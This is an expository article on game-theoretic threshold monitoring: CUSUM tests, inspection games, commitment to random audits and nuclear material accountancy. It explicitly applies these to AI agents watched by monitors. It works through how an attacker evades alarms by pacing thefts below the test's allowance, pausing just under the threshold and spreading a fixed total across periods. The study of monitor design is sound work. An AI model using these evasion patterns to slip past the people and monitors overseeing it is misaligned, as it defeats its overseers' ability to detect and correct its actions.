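# The game theory of threshold monitoring against attackers who set their own pace

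## The monitor, the alarm threshold and the attacker who sets the pace

Threshold monitoring means tracking a quantity and raising an alarm when it crosses a fixed value, the threshold. Banks monitor accounts this way, nuclear inspectors monitor stocks of material, and AI developers monitor what their software agents do. Game theory applies when the party being watched, the attacker, knows about the alarm and can plan around it. The attacker wants to do harm without setting off the alarm, while the monitor wants to catch the attacker early without raising too many false alarms. The theory works out what each side does when it expects the other to play well.

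Slow attacks are an old form of fraud. Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, list classic cases such as rounding thousands of transactions to the nearest penny and keeping the difference, or taking one coin from every fare box of a transit agency. The thief relies on normal fluctuations in balances and stocks to hide each small loss.

### A bin of coffee

Shop stock shows how large the variation can be. Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, compared the records of 11 British supermarkets with physical counts and found that about 65% of products did not match. The median gap was 3 units where the shelf held less than the record and 4 units where it held more. Theft is one cause, but so are spoilage, delivery mistakes, till errors and misplaced goods, so a missing packet is weak evidence of theft.

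Suppose a grocer sells coffee beans loose from a bin. Every night the grocer weighs the bin, notes any shortfall from the weight expected from the till records, and then corrects the record so that the shortfall doesn't carry over to the next night. Even without theft, till errors make the shortfall vary around zero. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (their typical size) of 1 kg, and the grocer searches the staff's bags whenever a night's shortfall exceeds 3 kg.

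This test can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm when nobody has stolen anything, and a miss is a theft that raises no alarm. Lowering the threshold makes misses less likely but false alarms more frequent. At 3 kg, till errors alone set off the alarm on about one night in 741, and a thief who takes 3 kg in one night has an even chance of escaping, since the alarm depends on whether that night's error is positive. If the grocer lowers the threshold to 2 kg, the same thief escapes only 16% of the time, but false alarms come about every 44 nights. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the statistics, treats this trade-off as a central problem in designing such tests. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires better measurements or a better use of the same ones.

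Because the monitor checks every night, it is natural to measure false alarms by the time between them. The statistician E. S. Page proposed this in 1954, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of later work in the field. The average time between alarms when nobody is attacking is called the false-alarm interval, written γ. The grocer's 3 kg test has γ = 741 nights, or about two years, which is tolerable for one bin. But the supermarkets in the study by Rekik and colleagues stocked between about 5,800 and 18,400 products each, and a store that ran this test every night on 15,000 products would face some 20 false alarms a night. In practice, the burden of false alarms determines γ, which then determines the threshold.

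### One reading or a running total

The grocer's test looks at tonight's shortfall and forgets all the earlier ones. A running-total test, which statisticians call CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps them. Write x(t) for the shortfall on night t, start from S(0) = 0, and update every night by

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k),

with an alarm as soon as S(t) reaches a threshold h. Each night the test adds the new shortfall to the old total and takes off a fixed allowance k. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero.

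The reset prevents a long run of honest nights from delaying the alarm once theft begins. Without it, the total would fall by k on an average honest night. With k = 0.5, it would stand near −50 after a hundred honest nights, and a thief who then began taking 1 kg a night could continue for about 110 nights before triggering an alarm.

To compare the two tests fairly, both must have the same false-alarm interval, as *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out for detectors in industrial control systems. The software company SigmaXL calculates that a running total with k = 0.5 and a threshold of h = 4.77 has the same interval as a single-reading test at three standard deviations. That interval is 370 readings if the tests check for both surpluses and shortfalls. It is twice as long if they check only for shortfalls, which gives the grocer's 741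 nights.

The table shows the results of both tests on ten nights of invented till errors. In one version, a thief takes 4 kg on night 4 and nothing else, and in the other, a thief takes 1 kg every night.

| Night | Till error | One large theft: shortfall | Running total S | Small thefts: shortfall | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
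| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 3.6 (single-reading alarm) | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 6 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 (running-total alarm) |
| 9 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.2 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | – | – |

The single-reading test catches the large theft at once, because 3.6 is above 3. The running total jumps from 0.3 to 0.3 + 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.4, climbs to 4.2 the next night, and then falls without reaching 4.77. With the small thefts, no single shortfall exceeds 2.3, so the single-reading test raises no alarm. On average it would need 44 nights to catch this thief. The running total gains about half a kilogram a night and crosses 4.77 on night 8, when 8 kg are gone.

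This supports running both tests, but neither detects a more patient thief who takes 0.4 kg a night over the same ten nights. The largest shortfall is then 1.7, and the running total never rises above 1.5. The thief still takes 4 kg in all, as much as the large theft would have yielded. Because the nightly theft is below the allowance k, the running total tends to fall back towards zero. Errors will eventually add up enough to trigger an alarm, but the grocer may wait a long time for it.

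Choosing the allowance k means guessing the thief's pace. For bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the evidence that one reading x gives for a thief of pace μ, as against no thief, is the log-likelihood ratio μ(x − μ/2). Adding up that evidence is the same as adding up x − k with k = μ/2, apart from a change of scale, so k = 0.5 suits a thief who takes 1 kg a night. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, cite a proof by George Moustakides that if the guess is right, no rule with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter average delay in the worst case. The proof takes the size of the change as given, but a thief can choose it.

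### What the attacker chooses

Two of an attacker's four choices are the total harm to do and the pace, which is the harm done per unit of time. For a given total, a slower pace lowers the chance of an alarm on any given night but exposes the attacker for more nights. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, therefore measure damage as the pace multiplied by the average time to detection. The most damaging attack by this measure may be neither the slowest nor the fastest.

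A thief who can see or guess the running total can also choose when to start. If bad luck at the till has already raised the total to 3, another 1.77 will trigger an alarm, so the thief starts when the total is zero.

Finally, the attacker chooses when to stop, and whether to stop for good. In the table, the thief who takes 1 kg a night could have paused after night 7, when S stood at 3.8. S would have risen to 4.4 on night 8, just short of an alarm, and fallen to 2.5 on night 9. The thief would have kept 7 kg and could have started again. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes this on-off attack against power networks, and traces the weakness to the test being designed on the assumption that a change continues once it begins.

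In a factory, it is reasonable to assume that a fault will not react to the monitor. Running-total tests come from quality control, where the "attack" is a worn tool or a bad batch of steel. A worn tool does not spoil fewer parts because the inspector's chart is close to the alarm threshold. The engineer can therefore study past faults, choose the settings k and h to suit them, and expect the next fault to be similar. Past cases are a poor guide to a thief, because the settings change what the next thief does. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, use this difference to separate inspection games, which grew out of arms control and involve a strategic adversary, from inspection for quality control, which does not.

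### Equilibrium, mixed strategy and commitment

In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, though the outcome need not be good for either. Ekström and colleagues work out an equilibrium for an account holder who is unsure whether there is a thief and can shut the thief out at a fixed cost. If that cost is low enough, the account holder acts once the estimated probability of a thief reaches a certain level. The thief steals fastest while suspicion is low and slows down as it grows. For higher costs, they find an equilibrium in which the account holder acts at random times, at a rate that depends on the level of suspicion.

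A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a grocer has time to search bags on only one of two nights, and a thief plans to steal on one of them. If the grocer always searches on Monday, the thief learns to steal on Tuesday. If the thief always steals on Tuesday, the grocer moves the search to Tuesday, and the thief then has a reason to switch back to Monday. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the grocer instead picks the night by tossing a coin, the chance of catching the thief is one half whichever night the thief picks. If the thief tosses a coin too, neither can do better by changing, so they are in equilibrium. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if the players may randomise in this way. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) bases its survey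 of security games on this result.

Commitment changes the order of play. The monitor announces a rule it must follow, and the attacker then responds. Announcing a fixed rule often helps the attacker. If a grocer promises to search on Monday, a thief can steal on Tuesday. Announcing that a coin toss will pick the day gives nothing away, and committing to a random rule can even benefit the monitor. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows this for an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover. When neither side commits, both randomise and some violations occur. When the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. This is because an uncommitted inspector would slack off if nobody cheated, so the equilibrium without commitment needs some cheating to keep the inspector at work. A committed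 inspector has to follow the schedule even if nobody cheats.

An alarm threshold in software is also a commitment, because the program applies it every time, and the commitment is fixed. What the attacker knows therefore matters a great deal. In both papers by Ramtin and colleagues, the attacker knows γ and chooses a pace to suit it.

Three questions remain. Which equilibria arise when the attacker controls the total, the pace, and when to start and stop, and how much harm gets through in each? Can a monitor do better than a fixed threshold by adding penalties or random audits (close inspections whose timing does not depend on the running total)? Do tests support the theory when the attacker is an AI system and the monitor is often another one?

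## The inspection game in one round and over many

The inspection game reduces monitoring to one decision on each side. The attacker chooses whether to break a rule, and at the same time the monitor chooses whether to inspect. There is no threshold and, in the basic version, no measurement error, so an inspection always finds any violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the uses of such games in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

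### One round

An attacker who breaks the rule unnoticed gains g, and one whom the monitor catches loses p. Obeying brings zero. If the monitor inspects with probability y, a violation is worth on average

(1 − y)g − yp,

which is zero when y = g/(g + p). If the monitor inspected more often than this, the attacker would always obey, and the monitor could then save money by not inspecting at all. If the monitor inspected less often, the attacker would always violate, and inspecting every time would pay. In equilibrium, the monitor therefore inspects with probability exactly g/(g + p), which leaves the attacker indifferent.

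The violation rate follows from the monitor's payoffs in the same way. Let c be the cost of an inspection and B the benefit of catching a violation instead of missing it. If the attacker violates with probability x, an inspection brings xB on average and costs c, so the monitor is indifferent when x = c/B.

In the grocer's bag searches, g = 1, p = 4, c = 1 and B = 10. The grocer searches on 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of nights, and the thief steals on 1/10 = 10% of nights. The thief gains nothing on average, since the losses on search nights cancel the profits on the others.

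Now suppose the penalty rises from 4 to 9. At the old search rate of 20%, theft would bring 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 on average, so the thief would stop. The grocer would then find nothing and cut back on searches until the rate halved to 1/(1 + 9) = 10%, where theft breaks even again. The theft rate in the new equilibrium is still 10%, because neither the cost of a search nor the benefit of a catch has changed. Lowering the cost of a search to c = 0.5 would reduce the theft rate to 5%.

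The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990) argued that this holds for crime and policing under many conditions. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) reached the same result in a model where both sides lack some information about each other and in one with more than two options, but acknowledged that other models of police and public give different results. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the game to AI systems that check each other's work. It calls the result the "paradox of penalties" and cites laboratory experiments in which offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

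The result depends on the assumption that the penalty is not part of the monitor's own payoffs. This assumption fails when a transport company keeps the fines it collects. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses this case for ticket checks in Munich. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but pays the fine if an inspector comes. The equilibrium rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine. This is again g/(g + p), where g is the fare and p is the fine minus the fare. The share of passengers who dodge the fare is the cost of a check divided by the fine. Doubling the fine would therefore halve fare-dodging, because each catch would earn the company twice as much.

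In this equilibrium, the fines exactly pay for the checks. Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines covered only about half the cost, although according to Avenhaus the rate of checks was close to the rate given by the formula. The inspectors must then have found about half as many fare-dodgers as the model predicts. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that regular fare-dodgers recognise and avoid the inspectors, so the checks aren't really random.

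Two sides that adjust to each other may never settle at the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. In very large groups, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without reaching it. In smaller groups, chance eventually eliminates one of the two behaviours in each group, and high penalties make crime more likely to disappear. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, while moderate ones work worst. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty stops mattering.

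That restores some effect of penalties, but a calculating attacker can escape it. Ishikawa and Fontanari's citizens only imitate each other, so once nobody commits crimes, there is no criminal left to copy. A thief who can work out that the grocer has stopped searching can start stealing without copying anyone.

### Announcing the inspection rate

Suppose the benefit of 10 is an avoided loss, so that a missed theft costs the grocer 10 and a search prevents it. In equilibrium, the grocer then loses an average of 1 a night, regardless of how often the grocer searches. Searching every night costs 1 a night, and never searching costs the same on average because a theft occurs one night in ten.

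If the grocer can make a binding promise to search on 21% of nights, chosen at random, theft brings the thief 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 on average. The thief therefore stops, and the grocer pays only for the searches, at 0.21 a night. Searching one percentage point more often than in equilibrium cuts the grocer's cost by almost four fifths.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, introduced this form of commitment, which later authors call inspector leadership. He pointed out that only the inspector can commit to a random schedule in advance, because a party that has already promised to obey cannot openly threaten to break its word. Any smaller increase would work in place of the extra percentage point. Von Stengel shows that in the equilibrium with commitment, the monitor announces exactly 20% and the attacker obeys despite being indifferent.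 If the attacker did anything else, the monitor could force obedience by raising the rate slightly.

The promise has to convince the thief as well as bind the grocer. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a study of people who game automated decisions, states that when audits are hidden or the auditor is not bound to carry them out, people respond to the audit rate they believe in. A thief who believes the grocer's rate is 15% when it is really 21% expects theft to bring 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 and steals.

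If the grocer commits to a search rate, penalties deter theft again. A heavier penalty makes theft less attractive at any fixed search rate, and with p = 9 the grocer needs to search only slightly more than 10% of the time. Heavier penalties did not reduce theft before because the grocer was free to respond by searching less.

Inspections that rely on measurements also produce false alarms, and these give a further reason to commit. Avenhaus considers a test that accuses an honest party with probability α, at a cost f to that party. The attacker then obeys if the probability of detecting a violation is greater than

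(g + fα)/(g + p).

False alarms raise the detection rate needed to deter violations, because they reduce the reward for honesty. With g = 1, p = 4, f = 1 and a false-alarm probability α of 5%, the required rate rises from 20% to 21%. If the monitor cannot commit to a strategy, some violations remain in equilibrium, because false alarms discourage testing as inspection costs do. A monitor who can commit always runs the test and announces α, which is equivalent to announcing the threshold. The best choice is the lowest α that still deters violations.

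Avenhaus and Krieger note that commitment makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Each side in such a game can reveal its best mixed strategy without losing anything. Inspection costs and false alarms matter because the monitor's losses from them bring the attacker no equal gain, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

### Few visits over many periods

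A monitor often has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. Dresher's 1962 RAND paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied this problem for arms control treaties. An inspector might be allowed to examine only a certain number of items from an assembly line, or of earth tremors that could be hidden nuclear tests.

In Dresher's game, the monitor has m visits to make over n periods, and the attacker may commit one violation, in any period, or none. A visit catches a violation only if both fall in the same period. The attacker sees each visit as it happens and so knows how many are left. The attacker's payoff is 1 for an uncaught violation, −1 for a caught one, and 0 for no violation. The monitor's payoffs are the negatives of these.

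Write V(n, m) for the attacker's average gain when both sides play well. If no visits are left, the attacker violates safely, so V(n, 0) = 1. If there are as many visits as periods, the monitor can inspect every time and V(n, n) = 0. Between these extremes, the two sides play a two-by-two game in each period, with these payoffs to the attacker:

| | Attacker obeys for now | Attacker violates |
|---|---|---|
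| Monitor visits | V(n−1, m−1) | −1 |
| Monitor does not visit | V(n−1, m) | 1 |

As in the one-round game, the monitor picks the visiting probability y that makes the attacker indifferent:

y·V(n−1, m−1) + (1 − y)·V(n−1, m) = 1 − 2y.

Solving for y and substituting it back gives the recursion

V(n, m) = [V(n−1, m−1) + V(n−1, m)] / [2 + V(n−1, m−1) − V(n−1, m)].

With one visit and two periods, V(2, 1) = (1 + 0)/(2 + 1 − 0) = 1/3. Repeating the step gives 1/2 for three periods, 3/5 for four and 2/3 for five. Dresher found the general solution. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n, then

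V(n, m) = C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

For five periods and one visit, this is 4/(1 + 5) = 2/3, so a single visit takes away only a third of what the attacker would gain with no inspections. The gain falls to 3/8 with two visits, 2/13 with three and 1/31 with four.

The monitor's best schedule for the single visit is to come in each of the first four periods with probability 1/6 and in the last with probability 1/3. An attacker who has waited until the last period without seeing a visit knows that one is coming, and obeys. A visit in the last period therefore only reduces the attacker's gain from 1 to zero, while an earlier visit can catch the attacker and turn the gain of 1 into a loss of 1. The last period needs twice the probability so that the chance of a visit then discourages waiting as much as the chance of an earlier visit discourages acting.

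### More than one violation

Von Stengel allows the attacker up to k violations, at most one per period, each with its own reward. His example is the theft of nuclear material in several steps, where the last theft may be worth most because it completes a bomb. The attacker keeps the rewards from earlier successes, but the game ends when the inspector catches a violation on a visit. The penalty is b times the reward for that violation.

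If r(1) is the reward for the first violation, r(2) for the second and so on, the attacker's average gain is

[r(1)·C(n−1, m) + r(2)·C(n−2, m) + … + r(k)·C(n−k, m)] / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i)·b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m. With b = 1 and k = 1, this is Dresher's formula. With five periods, one visit, b = 1 and three violations worth 1 each, the gain is (4 + 3 + 2)/6 = 1.5. If the whole reward of 3 comes with the first violation, it rises to 2, and if it comes only with the third, it falls to 1. An attacker who has to complete a series before getting anything is easier to stop, because one catch ruins the whole plan.

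The monitor's best schedule is the same in all these cases. The probability of a visit is s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m), which depends on b and on the periods and visits left, but not on how many violations the attacker still plans or what they are worth. This helps because a monitor who didn't visit last week usually doesn't know whether anything happened then. Von Stengel proves that this independence holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. With a flat penalty, the monitor would need to know about violations that no visit has found.

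So far a catch has counted as a win for the monitor. In arms control, a catch is bad for both sides because it means the treaty failed to prevent a violation. Von Stengel therefore also solves a version in which the monitor loses from a caught violation, though less than from a missed one. The table applies these formulas to five periods, one visit and one possible violation. The monitor loses 1 if it misses the violation and 0.5 if it catches it.

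| Commitment | Penalty b | Attacker never violates | Violation caught | Violation missed | Monitor's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 4% | 15% | 81% | 0.89 |
| No | 4 | 6% | 10% | 84% | 0.89 |
| Yes | 1 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Yes | 4 | 56% | 0% | 44% | 0.44 |

Without commitment, the heavier penalty leaves the monitor's average loss at 0.89. The attacker abstains slightly more often, but fewer violations are caught. The one-round result therefore still holds for the monitor's loss, though not exactly for the violation rate. With commitment, the same increase in the penalty cuts the loss by a third, because the monitor can delay the visit longer and so keep the attacker obedient longer.

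The violations that remain under commitment all come after the last visit. If the budget of visits is fixed and the attacker can count them, the attacker knows when none are left. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to choose the dates.

Whether the game continues after a catch also affects the inspection schedule. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe a firm with truckloads of toxic waste. It can dispose of each load legally at a cost of q or dump it in the river, which costs 1 if an inspector is watching and nothing otherwise. The game continues after a catch, and the firm can dump at most one load a day. If the firm has at least one load for every remaining day, the inspector should watch with probability q each day until their visits run out, however many days remain.

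With q = 1/2, twenty days and a single visit, the inspector therefore uses the visit on the first day half the time, even though the firm can then safely dump nineteen loads. This makes sense because today's choice doesn't change the firm's opportunities tomorrow, so each day is a separate one-round game. Dumping gains the firm q if the inspector is absent and loses it an extra 1 − q if the inspector is there, so g/(g + p) = q. In von Stengel's game, by contrast, a catch ends the game, so the monitor has a reason to save visits for later.

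### When the gain depends on the time to detection

A visit in Dresher's game catches a violation only in the period when it happens. Many violations leave traces, so a later visit can still find them, and the attacker gains more the longer detection takes. Avenhaus and Krieger treat the two cases separately because international nuclear inspections aim both to detect a theft of material as early as possible and to detect it before the thief could turn the material into a weapon. That conversion takes from about seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

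In the basic timing game, the monitor makes one extra visit during the year and a thorough inspection at the end that finds any violation. The attacker starts one violation during the year, and the next inspection detects it. The attacker tries to maximize the time between start and detection, while the monitor tries to minimize it. The outcome depends heavily on whether the attacker can see the extra visit, as with inspectors at the gate, or not, as with remote surveillance.

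Suppose first that the attacker can see the visit. An attacker who starts on 1 January stays undetected until the visit, and one who starts right after the visit stays undetected until the end of the year. These two times add up to twelve months no matter when the visit takes place, so one of the plans must give the attacker at least six months on average. The monitor can hold the attacker to six months by visiting on 1 July every year, so a fixed, public date is as good as any random one. This is the solution of a model by Avenhaus and M. J. Canty for inspections without errors.

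If the attacker can't see the visit, they can't use the second plan, and randomising helps the monitor. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a visit that can take place only at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The monitor should choose these dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. An attacker who starts on 1 January then has on average 1/3 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 3 = 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, before the visit, and no other starting date does better. Choosing the three dates with equal probability would be no better than a fixed visit in the middle of the year, because an attacker who starts on 1 January would again have six months on average.

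If the visit can fall on any day, the average drops to 1/e of the year, about 37% or 4.4 months. H. Diamond solved this version in 1982. The monitor never visits after mid-August, about 63% of the way through the year, because the year-end inspection is then near enough. The attacker starts on 1 January with probability 37% and otherwise at a random date before mid-August. An attacker who starts in mid-August, just as visits stop being possible, is certain to have the remaining 4.4 months, and every earlier start gives the same time on average.

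Hiding the visit from the attacker still shortens the average detection time when the visit can miss a violation. According to the formulas in Avenhaus, if a visit misses a violation with probability β, the average detection time is 1/(2 − β) of the year when the attacker can see the visit and e^(−(1−β)) of the year when the attacker can't. With β = 20%, the average is 6.7 months for a visible visit and 5.4 months for a hidden one.

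Hidden visits also reduce the penalty needed to deter an attacker. If the attacker gains d for a full undetected year and incurs a penalty b when caught, violating is worth d times the average detection time, minus b. With one reliable visit, the penalty must exceed half of d if the attacker can see the visit, but 37% of d is enough if the visit is hidden. In the timing game, a monitor who randomises the date but lets the attacker see the visit loses this benefit. In Dresher's game, randomising helps even when the attacker sees every visit, because no later visit can make up for one that comes in the wrong period.

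The timing games are closer to the problem of the slow thief because their measure of harm grows with the time to detection. But the gain per day is fixed, and the attacker chooses only when to start. In the other games, the attacker chooses whether and when to violate, and in von Stengel's version also how often, but each violation is a single act of a given size, and an inspection is as likely to find a small theft as a large one. In these games, a thief who wants 4 kg of coffee cannot make each theft harder to notice by taking 0.4 kg on each of ten nights. When the chance of detection depends on size, splitting the violation into smaller parts can become the attacker's best choice, as *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows for people gaming automated decisions.

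## Spreading a fixed total over time

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a certain amount of plutonium or uranium, and more than that adds little. Once it has decided to take the material from an inspected plant, it has to choose how to spread that fixed total over time. *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues, 1982) describes the two extremes. In an abrupt diversion, the attacker takes a large amount within a short time, such as a week. In a protracted diversion, it takes many small amounts over something like a year. The monitor has to be ready for both extremes and everything in between.

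### Material unaccounted for

The monitor watches a balance. For one area of a plant and one period, it takes the measured stock at the start, I(0), adds the measured net inflow D (receipts minus shipments), and subtracts the measured stock at the end, I(1):

MUF = I(0) + D − I(1).

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If a plant starts the month with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, the books show 105 kg. If the inspectors then find 103 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. The grocer's nightly coffee shortfall is calculated the same way.

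With perfect measurements and no losses, the MUF would always be zero. In practice it varies around zero in a bell curve, and the monitor raises an alarm when the MUF exceeds a threshold. Because inspectors must reach a verdict for each year, papers on nuclear accounting usually fix the probability α of any false alarm during the year, whereas quality control fixes the false-alarm interval γ.

The errors of successive months are linked. January's closing stock is also February's opening stock, so if the inspectors overstate it by 1 kg, January's MUF comes out 1 kg too low and February's 1 kg too high. But a scale that always reads slightly high on incoming material makes every month's MUF too high.

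### The best guaranteed detection probability

Suppose the attacker takes amounts m(1), m(2), …, m(n) in the n periods, with a total of M. The monitor sees the MUF values x(1), …, x(n) and may combine them in any way, as long as the false-alarm probability for the whole year stays at α. The monitor wants to maximize the guaranteed detection probability, which is the probability of detection against the attacker's best pattern. Avenhaus and Jaech solved this problem in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), and Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg restate the solution in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985).

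Let m and x be the two lists written as column vectors, and let e be a column of n ones. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the errors, with the variance of each period's error on the diagonal and the covariances between periods elsewhere. Then Σe is the list of row sums of Σ, and e'Σe is the sum of all entries of Σ, which is the variance of the error in the yearly total.

Start with a monitor who knows the pattern m. By a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares how probable the readings are with and without the diversion. For bell-curve errors, the logarithm of that ratio is

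m'Σ⁻¹x − ½ m'Σ⁻¹m.

Only the first term depends on the readings, so the monitor adds up the readings with the weights Σ⁻¹m and raises an alarm if the result is too high. This weighted sum has a variance of m'Σ⁻¹m, and the diversion raises its average from zero to the same amount. The detection probability is therefore

Φ(√(m'Σ⁻¹m) − U(1−α)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and U is the inverse of Φ. For α = 5%, U(1−α) is 1.645.

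The attacker wants this probability to be low, and so looks for the pattern with total M that makes m'Σ⁻¹m as small as possible. At the minimum, moving a gram from one period to another must make no difference, which requires all the entries of Σ⁻¹m to be equal. The pattern must then be proportional to Σe, the row sums. Scaled to the right total, it is

m* = M·Σe / (e'Σe).

But the entries of Σ⁻¹m are also the monitor's weights. Against the pattern m*, the best test therefore gives every period the same weight, which means that it looks only at the sum of all the MUF values. Its detection probability is

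Φ(M/√(e'Σe) − U(1−α)).

The monitor already has the best test against m*, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the pattern, because the sum rises by M however the attacker divides the total. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, unlike in the games with a limited number of visits.

The row sum for a month is the covariance between that month's error and the error in the yearly total, so the attacker takes most in the months that add most to the uncertainty of the total. If all measurement errors are independent, the errors in the shared stock measurements cancel out, so the row sum for a month in the middle of the year is the variance of that month's flow measurements. The attacker then takes more in months when the plant measures its throughput less precisely.

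In the sum of the monthly balances, January's closing stock appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The other intermediate stocks cancel in the same way, leaving only the first and last stocks of the year. Measuring the stock every month therefore doesn't increase the guaranteed detection probability. This was disappointing, because frequent balances had been proposed partly in the hope of detecting more losses.

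### Eight kilograms in a year

This example applies the formulas above to an invented plant. An attacker needs 8 kg within twelve months. The monthly errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the monitor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

If the monitor tests the yearly sum, the error has a standard deviation of 2 × √12 = 6.9 kg, and the alarm threshold is 1.645 × 6.9 = 11.4 kg. The detection probability is Φ(8/6.9 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.49), or about 31%.

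If the monitor instead tests each month separately, each test may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.43%, because twelve of these add up to 5% for the year. The monthly threshold is then 5.3 kg. The results depend heavily on what the attacker does:

| Attacker's pattern | Detected by monthly thresholds | Detected by the yearly sum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg in one month | 92% | 31% |
| 4 kg in each of two months | 48% | 31% |
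| 2 kg in each of four months | 22% | 31% |
| 0.67 kg in each of twelve months | 12% | 31% |

Monthly thresholds work far better than a test on the sum against an attacker in a hurry. But an attacker who knows about them will spread the total evenly, which lowers the detection probability to 12%, and 5 percentage points of that are alarms that would have happened by chance anyway. The minimum detection probability, whatever schedule the attacker chooses, is 12% for the monthly tests and 31% for the test on the sum.

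A guarantee of 31% is still low. The theorem covers every possible test, so no better analysis of the same readings can raise it. To improve detection, the monitor needs better measurements or has to accept more false alarms. Halving the monthly error to 1 kg would raise the detection probability to 75%.

The monitor could also run both kinds of test. Avenhaus and colleagues warn in the 1985 report against running many procedures side by side, because their false alarms accumulate. The monitor can avoid this by dividing the allowed false-alarm probability between the tests. With 2.5% for the monthly tests and 2.5% for the yearly sum, the plant would detect an abrupt diversion at least 87% of the time and an even one at least 21% of the time. This seems sensible if the monitor thinks some attackers are impatient or badly informed. Against a calculating attacker, it weakens the guarantee to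 protect against a pattern the attacker would avoid.

The guarantee matters because it determines how large a penalty has to be. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) splits the problem into two games. The zero-sum game above gives the test and the diversion pattern for any α, and a one-round inspection game then gives α and the probability that the attacker diverts. As in the inspection games with false alarms, the attacker obeys if the detection probability is high enough for the given penalty. Leaving aside the losses from false alarms, a detection probability of 31% deters diversion if the penalty is a little over twice the gain, while at 12% the penalty has to be more than seven times the gain.

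### The price of waiting

The drawback of the yearly sum is that the monitor decides nothing until December. An attacker who takes all 8 kg in January faces the same 31% chance of detection as one who spreads it out, and has eleven months before the test. Converting metallic plutonium for a weapon takes only about a week.

The theorem ignores detection time because it measures success only by whether an alarm ever comes. Testing late raises the detection probability, but detecting a diversion quickly requires frequent tests. Avenhaus and Frick's *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems* (1974) had already studied this conflict for a monitor who divides the year into n periods and tests each one separately. It proved that a single yearly test has a higher guaranteed detection probability than any larger number of separate tests. If every stock-taking has the same error,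 the detection probability falls towards α as the number of periods grows, so in the limit an alarm is no more likely during a diversion than without one.

The loss can be large in practice. Avenhaus and Frick use data from a realistic case in which a year's flow measurements have a standard deviation of about 8 kg and the stock measurements are almost exact. At α = 5%, the formulas give a detection probability of about 99% for a 32 kg diversion with one yearly balance, but only about 59% with twelve separate monthly tests if the diversion is spread evenly.

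More periods bring the first chance of an alarm forward, so Avenhaus and Frick also calculated the average detection time. It first falls and then rises as the number of periods increases, because beyond a certain point the tests become too weak for the extra chances to make up for it. They recommend fixing a minimum detection probability and then choosing as many periods as it allows. In the 8 kg example, one test a year detects an even diversion 31% of the time, two tests 24%, three tests 20% and four tests 18%. A monitor who requires at least 20% can therefore test every four months.

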